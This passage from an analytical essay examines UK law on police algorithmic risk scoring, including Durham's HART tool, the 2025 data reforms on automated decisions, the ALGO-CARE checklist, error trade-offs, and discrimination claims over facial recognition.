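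The Act's definition of inaccurate data weakens the argument. Section 205 defines it as data that is "incorrect or misleading as to any matter of fact", and a forecast of what someone may do in the next two years is closer to an opinion. The Act also requires the police to distinguish facts from personal assessments as far as possible, which implies that they will hold opinions as well as facts. A court could well decide that a properly labelled forecast is not inaccurate merely because it is uncertain.

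The man would have a stronger case against the data behind the score, because whether an intelligence report concerns him or his brother is a matter of fact. If the police corrected the data, they would have good reason to run the model again.

### Automated decisions after the 2025 Act

The 2018 Act originally barred the police from taking significant decisions about people solely by automated means, unless the law required or authorised it. When the police took such a decision, they had to tell the person, who could then ask for a human decision. Grace called these safeguards "procedurally and substantively weak". People had to assert their rights themselves, and an officer who could still see the score might repeat the result. The rules also did not apply where a human was already involved.

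The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced these rules, and the new ones took full effect on 5 February 2026. Under the amended Data Protection Act 2018, the general bar now covers only significant decisions that rely on sensitive data, such as information about ethnicity or health. The police may take such a decision by automated means alone only if the person explicitly consents or the law requires or authorises it. For other significant automated decisions, they must have safeguards that let the person:

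- find out about the decision
- make representations about it
- get a human to intervene
- contest the result.

A decision now counts as solely automated if it had "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision rested on profiling. This helps when officers routinely follow the score. If the custody officer in the example merely approved the model's result, the man could argue that the safeguards applied to him.

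But the police can set aside those safeguards when this is necessary to avoid prejudicing the prevention or investigation of crime. They must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement, but need not tell the person about it. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

The police have gained more from the change than the people they score. The ICO, the data protection regulator, tells forces in *The Data Use and Access Act 2025 (DUAA)* (2025) that they can make significant automated decisions in more circumstances. Computer Weekly's *UK data reforms become law* reports that civil society groups argue the Act diminishes the right not to be subject to such decisions. Grace's criticism of the old rules still applies, since a second officer can look at the same score and agree with it. He suggested combining the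 two routes, so that a successful challenge under section 47(3) would keep the score from whoever reconsiders the decision.

### SyRI and transparency under Article 8

Grace turns to a Dutch case about benefit fraud for a better approach. The SyRI system combined records from several public bodies and flagged people for investigation. The Dutch government kept the system's risk model secret. The Netherlands Committee of Jurists for Human Rights and others sued, and in 2020 a court in The Hague held that the legislation behind SyRI breached Article 8.

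As Grace explains in his 2023 chapter, much of the court's reasoning concerned transparency. Nobody outside could check how SyRI's decision tree worked, so the court struggled to see how people could defend themselves against a risk report. It had the same concern about people whom SyRI had processed but not flagged, even though officials had to destroy their data within four weeks. It also saw transparency as a protection against unintended discrimination.

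*SyRI* avoids the main difficulty with Article 6, which is showing that the score determined a charge or a right. Under Article 8, a claimant has to show an interference with private life instead. A UK court could use the same reasoning against a police force that scored people in secret.

A UK court would not have to follow the Dutch ruling, because it comes from a first-instance court in another country. The Dutch judges were also reviewing legislation for linking large amounts of data about people mostly under no suspicion, whereas a custody tool scores people the police have already arrested. A campaign group also cannot bring a claim under the Human Rights Act unless it is itself a victim, so it would need to find an individual who knew, or could show, that the police had scored them.

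### ALGO-CARE

Oswald and colleagues proposed a more immediate remedy, a checklist with eight headings for police forces to work through when they adopt a tool.

| Heading | What the force should ask |
|---|---|
| Advisory | Does a human officer keep the discretion to decide? |
| Lawful | What policing purpose justifies the tool, and is the intrusion on privacy necessary and proportionate? |
| Granularity | Are the data and categories detailed enough to avoid broad-brush results? |
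| Ownership | Can the force inspect and change the code, or does a contract limit scrutiny? |
| Challengeable | How will the force audit the tool and, where appropriate, tell people about its use? |
| Accuracy | Does the tool match the policing aim, and can the force justify its errors and check them periodically? |
| Responsible | Is the use of the tool fair, transparent and in the public interest? |
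| Explainable | Can the force show how each factor affects the result, and provide an expert to explain it? |

The checklist's ownership questions cover a supplier's secrecy, and ideally a force would ask them before signing a contract. The last heading covers complexity. Oswald and colleagues compare the expert they have in mind to a forensic pathologist, who can explain technical findings to people who lack the training to reach them. A force has to consider whether it can justify its error rate, but the checklist sets no pass mark, so the force makes that judgement itself.

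Uptake of ALGO-CARE was considerable for a voluntary scheme. A committee of the National Police Chiefs' Council endorsed it in 2018, and Sheffield Hallam University counts nine forces that built it into their projects. The ICO included it in a toolkit for police data analytics. Sayer and colleagues (2025), writing about police algorithms in *RUDI*, call it one of the most comprehensive frameworks available, but note that forces still lacked national guidelines on how to proceed.

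### Proposals for legislation and the position in 2026

In 2023 Grace proposed going beyond a checklist, with a statutory code of practice that would bind the police and set clear, enforceable standards of transparency. A claimant could then point to a specific rule the police had broken, instead of asking a judge to work out what fairness requires.

In 2021 Grace made a more ambitious proposal, suggesting that Parliament debate a Predictive Policing (Technology) Bill, which could require the police to obtain authorisation for a new tool or a new use of data. He compares this with surveillance warrants under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, but wants the process to be more open because tools for managing offenders are not especially secret. Prior authorisation would protect people who never learn that the police have scored them, which judicial review cannot easily do. The comparison with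 warrants is imperfect because a warrant usually concerns a particular investigation, whereas a risk tool may score thousands of people and change whenever someone retrains it. The authorising body would therefore need technical staff and the power to re-examine a tool after approving it.

Statewatch found that police AI still lacks a specific legal basis, which suggests that no law of this kind is in force. Transparency depends mainly on general legislation. Forces must publish basic information about how they use personal data. People can ask to see what the police hold about them, but forces may withhold material that would prejudice an investigation. The 2025 Act made these requests somewhat less effective. According to the ICO, forces can take longer to answer complex requests and need only make reasonable searches. They also no longer have to log why staff looked at someone's data,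 which could make it harder to reconstruct how an officer used a score.

Freedom of information requests are another route, but similar exemptions apply. In 2024 the government required its own departments to publish records of their significant algorithmic tools but did not extend the requirement to the police.

### Can the police regulate themselves?

The best evidence for self-regulation comes from the West Midlands, where Grace sits on the ethics committee. The committee used the ALGO-CARE checklist to question the age of the data behind a proposed offender-scoring tool. Sheffield Hallam University reports that the police then applied their rules on keeping records, which removed a large number of people from the analysis. The university also credits the checklist with helping to persuade the National Data Analytics Solution to abandon a pilot that tried to predict serious violence, because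 the tool was unreliable. In both cases scrutiny came before routine use and without a court case, whereas a new statute might have taken years. Judges have also accepted looser arrangements. In a 2016 case about criminal records, the Court of Appeal said there was no general requirement for an independent overseer.

This evidence is limited, partly because Sheffield Hallam was describing its own research and had good reason to present it favourably. Both examples also involve a force with an unusually active committee, and even there the chief constable does not have to follow its advice. Grace points out that a chief constable might act unlawfully by ignoring the advice completely, but probably not by considering it and disagreeing.

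Those who write the standards may also be too close to the tools. Yeung and Harkens note that the model's technical designer and Durham's Sheena Urwin both co-wrote the HART paper, and say they do not understand why it declared no potential conflict of interest. The insiders' knowledge probably made the ALGO-CARE checklist more practical, but their involvement is a good reason for someone else to check the answers.

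The most serious objection is that the person with the score cannot directly enforce the checklist. The man refused diversion could not sue a force for answering the "explainable" questions badly. He would be in a better position if the force had published ALGO-CARE as its own policy, since public bodies must generally follow their published policies unless they have good reason not to. Grace's statutory code would give him that protection whether or not his force had volunteered for it.

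## Errors, bias and discrimination

In his 2019 article, Grace describes two sources of unfairness in algorithmic scores. The first is "data inequality". A model learns from past police records, so if officers watched some groups more closely than others, its forecasts will reflect that. The second is "accuracy bias", which arises because designers must decide which mistakes the tool should avoid and which it may make more often, even if the police records are perfect.

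### Skewed records

One of HART's predictors was the number of police intelligence reports about a person. In *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers*, Urwin (2016) tested the model on Durham's custody records from 2013. People rated low risk had an average of about two reports, compared with 47 for moderate risk and 71 for high risk. The count included reports whether or not they were true. Many of these people also had long criminal histories, so the reports were not arbitrary. But someone whom officers watch closely will collect reports faster than someone who behaves the same way and is watched less.

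Postcodes can have a similar effect. HART's developers acknowledged the risk of a feedback loop in a draft quoted in Big Brother Watch's *A Closer Look at Experian Big Data and Artificial Intelligence* (2018). If the police concentrate on the postcodes with the highest forecasts, they will arrest more people there, and the next version of the model will learn from those arrests.

Grace also cites evidence that prediction does not always worsen bias. In a randomised trial of predictive patrols in Los Angeles, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler found no effect on arrest rates for Black and Latino people. They added that their analysis could not show whether the arrests were already biased, which is the main concern about data inequality.

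The same problem affects tests of accuracy, because Durham judged HART's forecasts by later arrests. Urwin examined three people whom the model would have rated low risk but the police later arrested for serious offences. The police took no further action against two of them, and a court acquitted the third. The test still counted all three as dangerous people the model had missed. A dropped case does not prove innocence, but an error rate based on arrests partly measures police activity.

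### The dispute over Mosaic

HART's most controversial data came from Experian's Mosaic product. According to Big Brother Watch (2019), Mosaic sorted people into 66 types, one of them called "Asian Heritage", and drew on personal names linked to ethnicity. HART did not use ethnicity directly, but a category like this could introduce it indirectly.

In 2019, Grace called the criticisms "perhaps overblown" and suggested that using commercial data might be a "worthy compromise" if it made important decisions more accurate, but he gave no figure showing that it did. In his 2023 chapter, he writes that Mosaic data "can be a proxy for ethnicity". He does not say that he has changed his mind, but in that comment he accepts the central point of the criticisms.

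Big Brother Watch says Durham dropped Mosaic less than three weeks after the group's 2018 exposé. The developers had already written in a draft that they aimed to remove one of the two postcode predictors, though they did not say which. The publicity may have sped up a change that Durham was already considering. Experian later renamed "Asian Heritage" as "Large Family Living", but the category can still act as a proxy for ethnicity if it contains the same households.

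### Sensitivity, specificity and rare events

Two measures describe the errors that designers choose between:

- Sensitivity = high-risk people the tool flags ÷ all high-risk people
- Specificity = other people the tool leaves unflagged ÷ all other people

Designers can usually make a tool catch more dangerous people by having it flag people on weaker evidence, but it will then wrongly flag more harmless people too. Requiring stronger evidence usually has the opposite effect.

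Neither measure shows how likely a flagged person is to be dangerous, because that also depends on how common dangerous people are. In his 2021 chapter, Grace quotes an example from the mathematician John Haigh. An airport screening system misses one terrorist in 10,000 and wrongly stops one innocent passenger in 100,000. Suppose 50 million people use the airport in a year and 50 of them are terrorists. The system will very probably catch all 50, but also stop about 500 innocent people (50 million ÷ 100,000). Only 50 of the 550 people it stops, or about 9%, are terrorists.

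Grace presents this as a system that favours sensitivity, but its specificity of 99.999% is higher than its sensitivity of 99.99%. Most of its alarms are false because terrorists are rare. A police force that scores a large population for an uncommon crime will also get mostly false alarms, even with a very good tool.

### How Durham chose HART's errors

The method behind HART lets developers penalise some errors more heavily than others when they build the model, which then makes fewer of those errors. After looking at a series of test models, senior Durham officers chose to penalise underestimates of risk more heavily than overestimates, so that the model would make roughly two overestimates for each underestimate.

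Urwin tested HART on 14,882 custody events, comparing the forecast it would have made for each one with the person's arrests over the next two years.

| Forecast | Serious offence | Less serious offence | No offence | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 6.3% | 10.0% | 2.2% | 18.5% |
| Moderate risk | 4.9% | 32.5% | 13.6% | 51.0% |
| Low risk | 0.7% | 5.8% | 24.0% | 30.6% |
| All | 11.9% | 48.4% | 39.8% | 100% |

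HART put 62.8% of cases in the right category, down from 68.5% on the data used to build it. Its sensitivity for serious offending was 53%, and its specificity works out at about 86%. Only 34% of its high-risk forecasts were correct, although most of the people it wrongly rated high risk were arrested for a less serious offence.

HART largely did what Durham had asked for. Only 2.4% of the people it rated low risk were later arrested for a serious offence. The BBC's *Durham Police AI to help with custody decisions* made HART look more accurate, reporting that low-risk forecasts were accurate 98% of the time and high-risk forecasts 88%. Those figures match the rates at which HART avoided its worst errors. About 98% of low-risk forecasts were not followed by a serious offence, and 88% of high-risk forecasts were followed by an offence of some kind. Low-risk forecasts were fully correct 79%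 of the time, and high-risk forecasts 34%.

The categories also hid close calls. In one of Urwin's case studies, 248 of HART's 509 decision trees voted for high risk, 242 for moderate and 19 for low. The police did not arrest this person again in the next two years. If HART had been in use, the six-vote difference could have excluded them from Checkpoint, the scheme that kept some offenders out of court.

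Fair Trials counts 3,292 high-risk assessments during HART's years of use. If they were right as often as in the 2013 test, about 2,200 of them were wrong. Durham may have thought it reasonable to accept these errors in order to miss fewer dangerous people, but that decision was about values as well as statistics. Grace quotes the statistician Richard Berk and colleagues, who say that such trade-offs are matters for stakeholders and the political process. Grace suggests that a court could examine how the policymakers made their trade-off.

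### Did HART beat the officers?

The argument for HART was that it could use more past cases than any officer. The University of Cambridge's *Helping police make custody decisions using artificial intelligence* quotes the criminologist Lawrence Sherman, who points out that no one person could have seen the 100,000 or more custody decisions used to build the model.

Custody officers made their own forecasts for comparison, without seeing HART's. They recorded whether they expected the police to arrest the suspect again within two years, and whether they expected any of the new offences to be serious. In an early sample of 888 cases, HART rated 15.1% of suspects high risk, while the officers rated 6.4% high risk. HART and the officers agreed on a high-risk forecast in 1.6% of cases, or about 14 people.

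The main comparison covered people taken into custody between September 2016 and October 2017, who were followed for two years. Police Professional reports that HART was right 53.8% of the time and officers 52.2%. HART chose between three categories, so a coin flip is a poor benchmark, though Fair Trials says HART did no better than one. A fairer objection is that rating every suspect moderate risk in 2013 would have been right 48% of the time.

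In the preliminary results, HART also reportedly identified 89.8% of the people who returned to custody for a serious offence, compared with 81.2% for officers. These figures probably measure something else, because officers rated about 6% of suspects high risk. If about 12% of suspects were serious reoffenders, as in 2013, officers could have identified at most half of them.

Overall accuracy is also an incomplete test for HART, because its makers deliberately accepted extra false alarms in order to miss fewer dangerous people.

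### The cost of missing someone

Grace generally prefers specificity. In 2021 he wrote that police designers who put it ahead of sensitivity should "be applauded", because their tools would usually be less misleading. This overlooks the other kind of error, since a tool that rates a dangerous man low risk is also misleading, and his next victim may be harmed as a result.

His work on violence against women gives more weight to this danger. His 2023 chapter on partner violence, which The Living Library summarises, supports predictive work despite the risk of bias and inaccuracy. In his other 2023 chapter, Grace welcomes an Australian trial of such a predictive tool and quotes the campaign group AlgorithmWatch's verdict that the Spanish system VioGén "works".

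Later reports have been less encouraging. The Human Rights Research Center's *Spain's Gender Violence Detection Algorithm Reveals Failures in Saving Domestic Violence Victims* (2024) summarises a *New York Times* investigation. It discusses the case of Lobna Hemid, whose husband killed her in 2022. The centre recommends independent audits and human decision-making.

Human rights law gives the police reasons to worry about both kinds of error. Article 2, the right to life, requires them to take reasonable steps when they know, or ought to know, of a real and immediate risk to a particular person's life. In *Kurt v Austria* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights said that authorities dealing with domestic violence must assess the risk proactively and comprehensively. It did not require an algorithm, but a force that relied on a tool with low sensitivity could struggle to defend its assessment.

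Grace's two positions are compatible if the right balance between sensitivity and specificity depends on what happens after a flag. A false alarm that leads to a call from a support worker does limited harm to the woman who receives it. One that leads to daily police visits or a prosecution is much more serious. This favours sensitivity when a tool is used to offer protection to possible victims, and specificity when it is used to select people for coercive treatment. Partner violence is a difficult case because the same flag may lead to both protection and coercion.

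Designers also need to be clear about what they have measured. Grace notes that the Bristol database flagged about 450 children as at risk of sexual exploitation, with a reported accuracy of 80%. He infers that the model favoured sensitivity. If the figure means that 80% of the flags were right, then about 90 were wrong, but Grace would also need to know how many at-risk children the database missed to support his inference.

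### The choice in the West Midlands

West Midlands Police faced this choice with its proposed tool for finding "high harm offenders". Its data team produced several versions that favoured specificity, and the ethics committee praised the model's careful weighting. As the committee's vice-chair, Grace is partly describing his own judgement.

Specificity matters a great deal when a force scores hundreds of thousands of people. Suppose 8,000 of 500,000 people are dangerous. A tool with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity would find 6,400 of them and wrongly flag 49,200 others. A tool with 50% sensitivity and 99% specificity would find only 4,000 but wrongly flag just 4,920. Police teams with the capacity to handle about 8,000 people could make some use of the second list but very little of the first.

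The committee still delayed the project because it wanted a better explanation of how the force would guard against anti-Black bias in its older records. Its concern was justified, because a tool with high specificity across the whole population can still concentrate its remaining errors on one group.

### What an Article 14 claim has to prove

Article 14 applies only alongside another Convention right, so Grace suggests combining it with Article 8 or Article 6. Claimants must show that their case falls within the scope of the other right, but they need not prove a breach of it. They must also show that the police treated them differently because of a characteristic such as race, or that an apparently neutral tool had a disproportionate effect on their group. If they succeed, the police must justify the difference.

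Statistics can establish that effect, as they did in *DH v Czech Republic* (2007), a case about Roma children in special schools. But the police hold the data, and the two sides may reasonably choose different measures. Suppose the police later arrest 200 of the 1,000 people in one group and 100 of the 1,000 in another. In each group, a tool flags half of the people who are later arrested, and half of its flags are right. The force can say that a flag is equally reliable in both groups. Yet the tool wrongly flags 100 of the 800 people in the first group who are not arrested (12.5%) and 50 of the 900 in the second (5.6%), so such people are more than twice as likely to be flagged if they belong to the first group.

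Grace looks for guidance in the *Hemopo* case, heard by New Zealand's Waitangi Tribunal, which examines claims that the state has broken its treaty obligations to Māori. As Grace describes it, offender management software had treated *whānau*, roughly "family", as a sign of risk and so overestimated Māori reoffending. In 2005 the tribunal found that shortcomings in how officials had designed, introduced and evaluated the assessment breached a duty to protect Māori interests. The UK has no equivalent treaty, but the tribunal's focus on how officials developed the tool is useful.

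In the Canadian case, Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner, challenged psychological and statistical risk tests that the prison service had not shown to be valid for Indigenous people. He won at first instance in 2015 but lost on appeal in 2016 because he had not proved that the tests were biased. Grace's 2019 article ends its account with the appeal and treats the claim as a failure.

The Supreme Court of Canada had in fact ruled partly in Ewert's favour in June 2018. Canadian legislation required the prison service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that its information about offenders was accurate. The service had broken that duty because it had long known of concerns about the tests and had not properly investigated them. Ewert did not need to prove that the tests gave wrong results for Indigenous prisoners. His constitutional claims, including the equality claim, failed because the evidence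 was not strong enough. The final result supports Grace's broader argument better than the one he reported, because Ewert won on the duty to investigate but lost on discrimination.

Grace also applies the wrong test to racial discrimination. He says that a difference in treatment breaches Article 14 if it is "manifestly without reasonable foundation", a lenient standard that courts developed largely in welfare cases. Courts scrutinise racial discrimination much more closely. In *DH*, the Strasbourg court said that no difference based exclusively or decisively on ethnic origin could be justified, and it also took a strict approach to indirect discrimination. The UK Supreme Court recognised in *R (SC) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2021) that differences based on grounds such as race normally require very weighty reasons. An Article 14 claim about race is therefore stronger than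 Grace suggests once the claimant has the evidence, though getting that evidence may still be the hardest part.

### Why the equality duty may work better

Grace thinks the public sector equality duty might be "at least as useful" as human rights law for a group challenging an algorithm. Section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between groups. A police force must do this while developing or buying a tool, in practice by gathering evidence and assessing the likely effects. If the force failed to do this work, a claimant can point to that failure without first proving that the tool discriminates.

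The Court of Appeal's 2020 decision in *Bridges*, the Cardiff facial recognition case, strongly supports this view. South Wales Police had never taken reasonable steps to find out whether its software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer would not disclose its training data, for commercial reasons, but the court held that this did not excuse the force. It also held that having an officer check each match before acting was not enough. The judges found the force in breach of the equality duty even though there was no clear evidence that the software was biased.

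The force deleted the data of people who did not match the watchlist. This protected their privacy, but it meant the force could not compare error rates across everyone the cameras had scanned. Forces can avoid this conflict by testing the software separately on volunteers or suitable images.

The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and the legal group Foxglove brought a legal challenge against Home Office software that sorted visa applicants into red, amber and green categories, partly by nationality. They argued that it was discriminatory. The Home Office withdrew the software in August 2020, before the court could hear the case, and promised to redesign the process. It did not admit discrimination, and the case set no precedent because there was no judgment, but the two groups got much of what they wanted.

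The main objection to the equality duty is that it governs process and does not guarantee a fair outcome. A police force could test its software, find a racial disparity, consider it seriously and decide to keep using the software, and a court might still find that it had complied. The duty also gives individuals no right to damages. Someone who wants to challenge the outcome would need to rely on Article 14 or the Equality Act's separate ban on indirect discrimination.

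The duty can still make those claims easier, because the tests it requires may produce the statistics a claimant needs. A campaign group can also enforce the duty through judicial review, whereas it would have to be a victim to bring a claim under the Human Rights Act. This is an advantage when the people a tool affects do not know that the police have used it.

### Recent tests of police facial recognition

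The clearest recent evidence of bias concerns facial recognition searches of stored images. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) covers the National Physical Laboratory's independent tests of the algorithm that police use to search faces on the Police National Database. The laboratory measured how often the software wrongly suggested a match for someone who was not in the database. At one of the lower match thresholds, this happened in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate for Black women was 9.9%.

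Raising the threshold reduces these errors but also produces fewer leads. In December 2025 the *Guardian* and Liberty Investigates reported that police chiefs had raised it because of concerns about bias, then reversed the decision after forces complained. The share of searches that produced possible matches had fallen from 56% to 14%. Grace described this trade-off between sensitivity and specificity, and in this case the errors also differ by race. After *Bridges*, a force that chose the lower threshold would need to show that it had properly considered who the extra errors would affect.

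Live facial recognition in London makes far fewer mistakes, but they may affect racial groups unevenly. The Metropolitan Police reported ten false alerts from about three million faces scanned in the year to September 2025, and eight of the ten involved Black people. Ten cases are too few to establish a rate for each group, and the racial breakdown also depends on where the force put its cameras and who was on its watchlists. Controlled tests can separate the software's errors from the effects of those choices, but the equality duty covers both the software and the choices.
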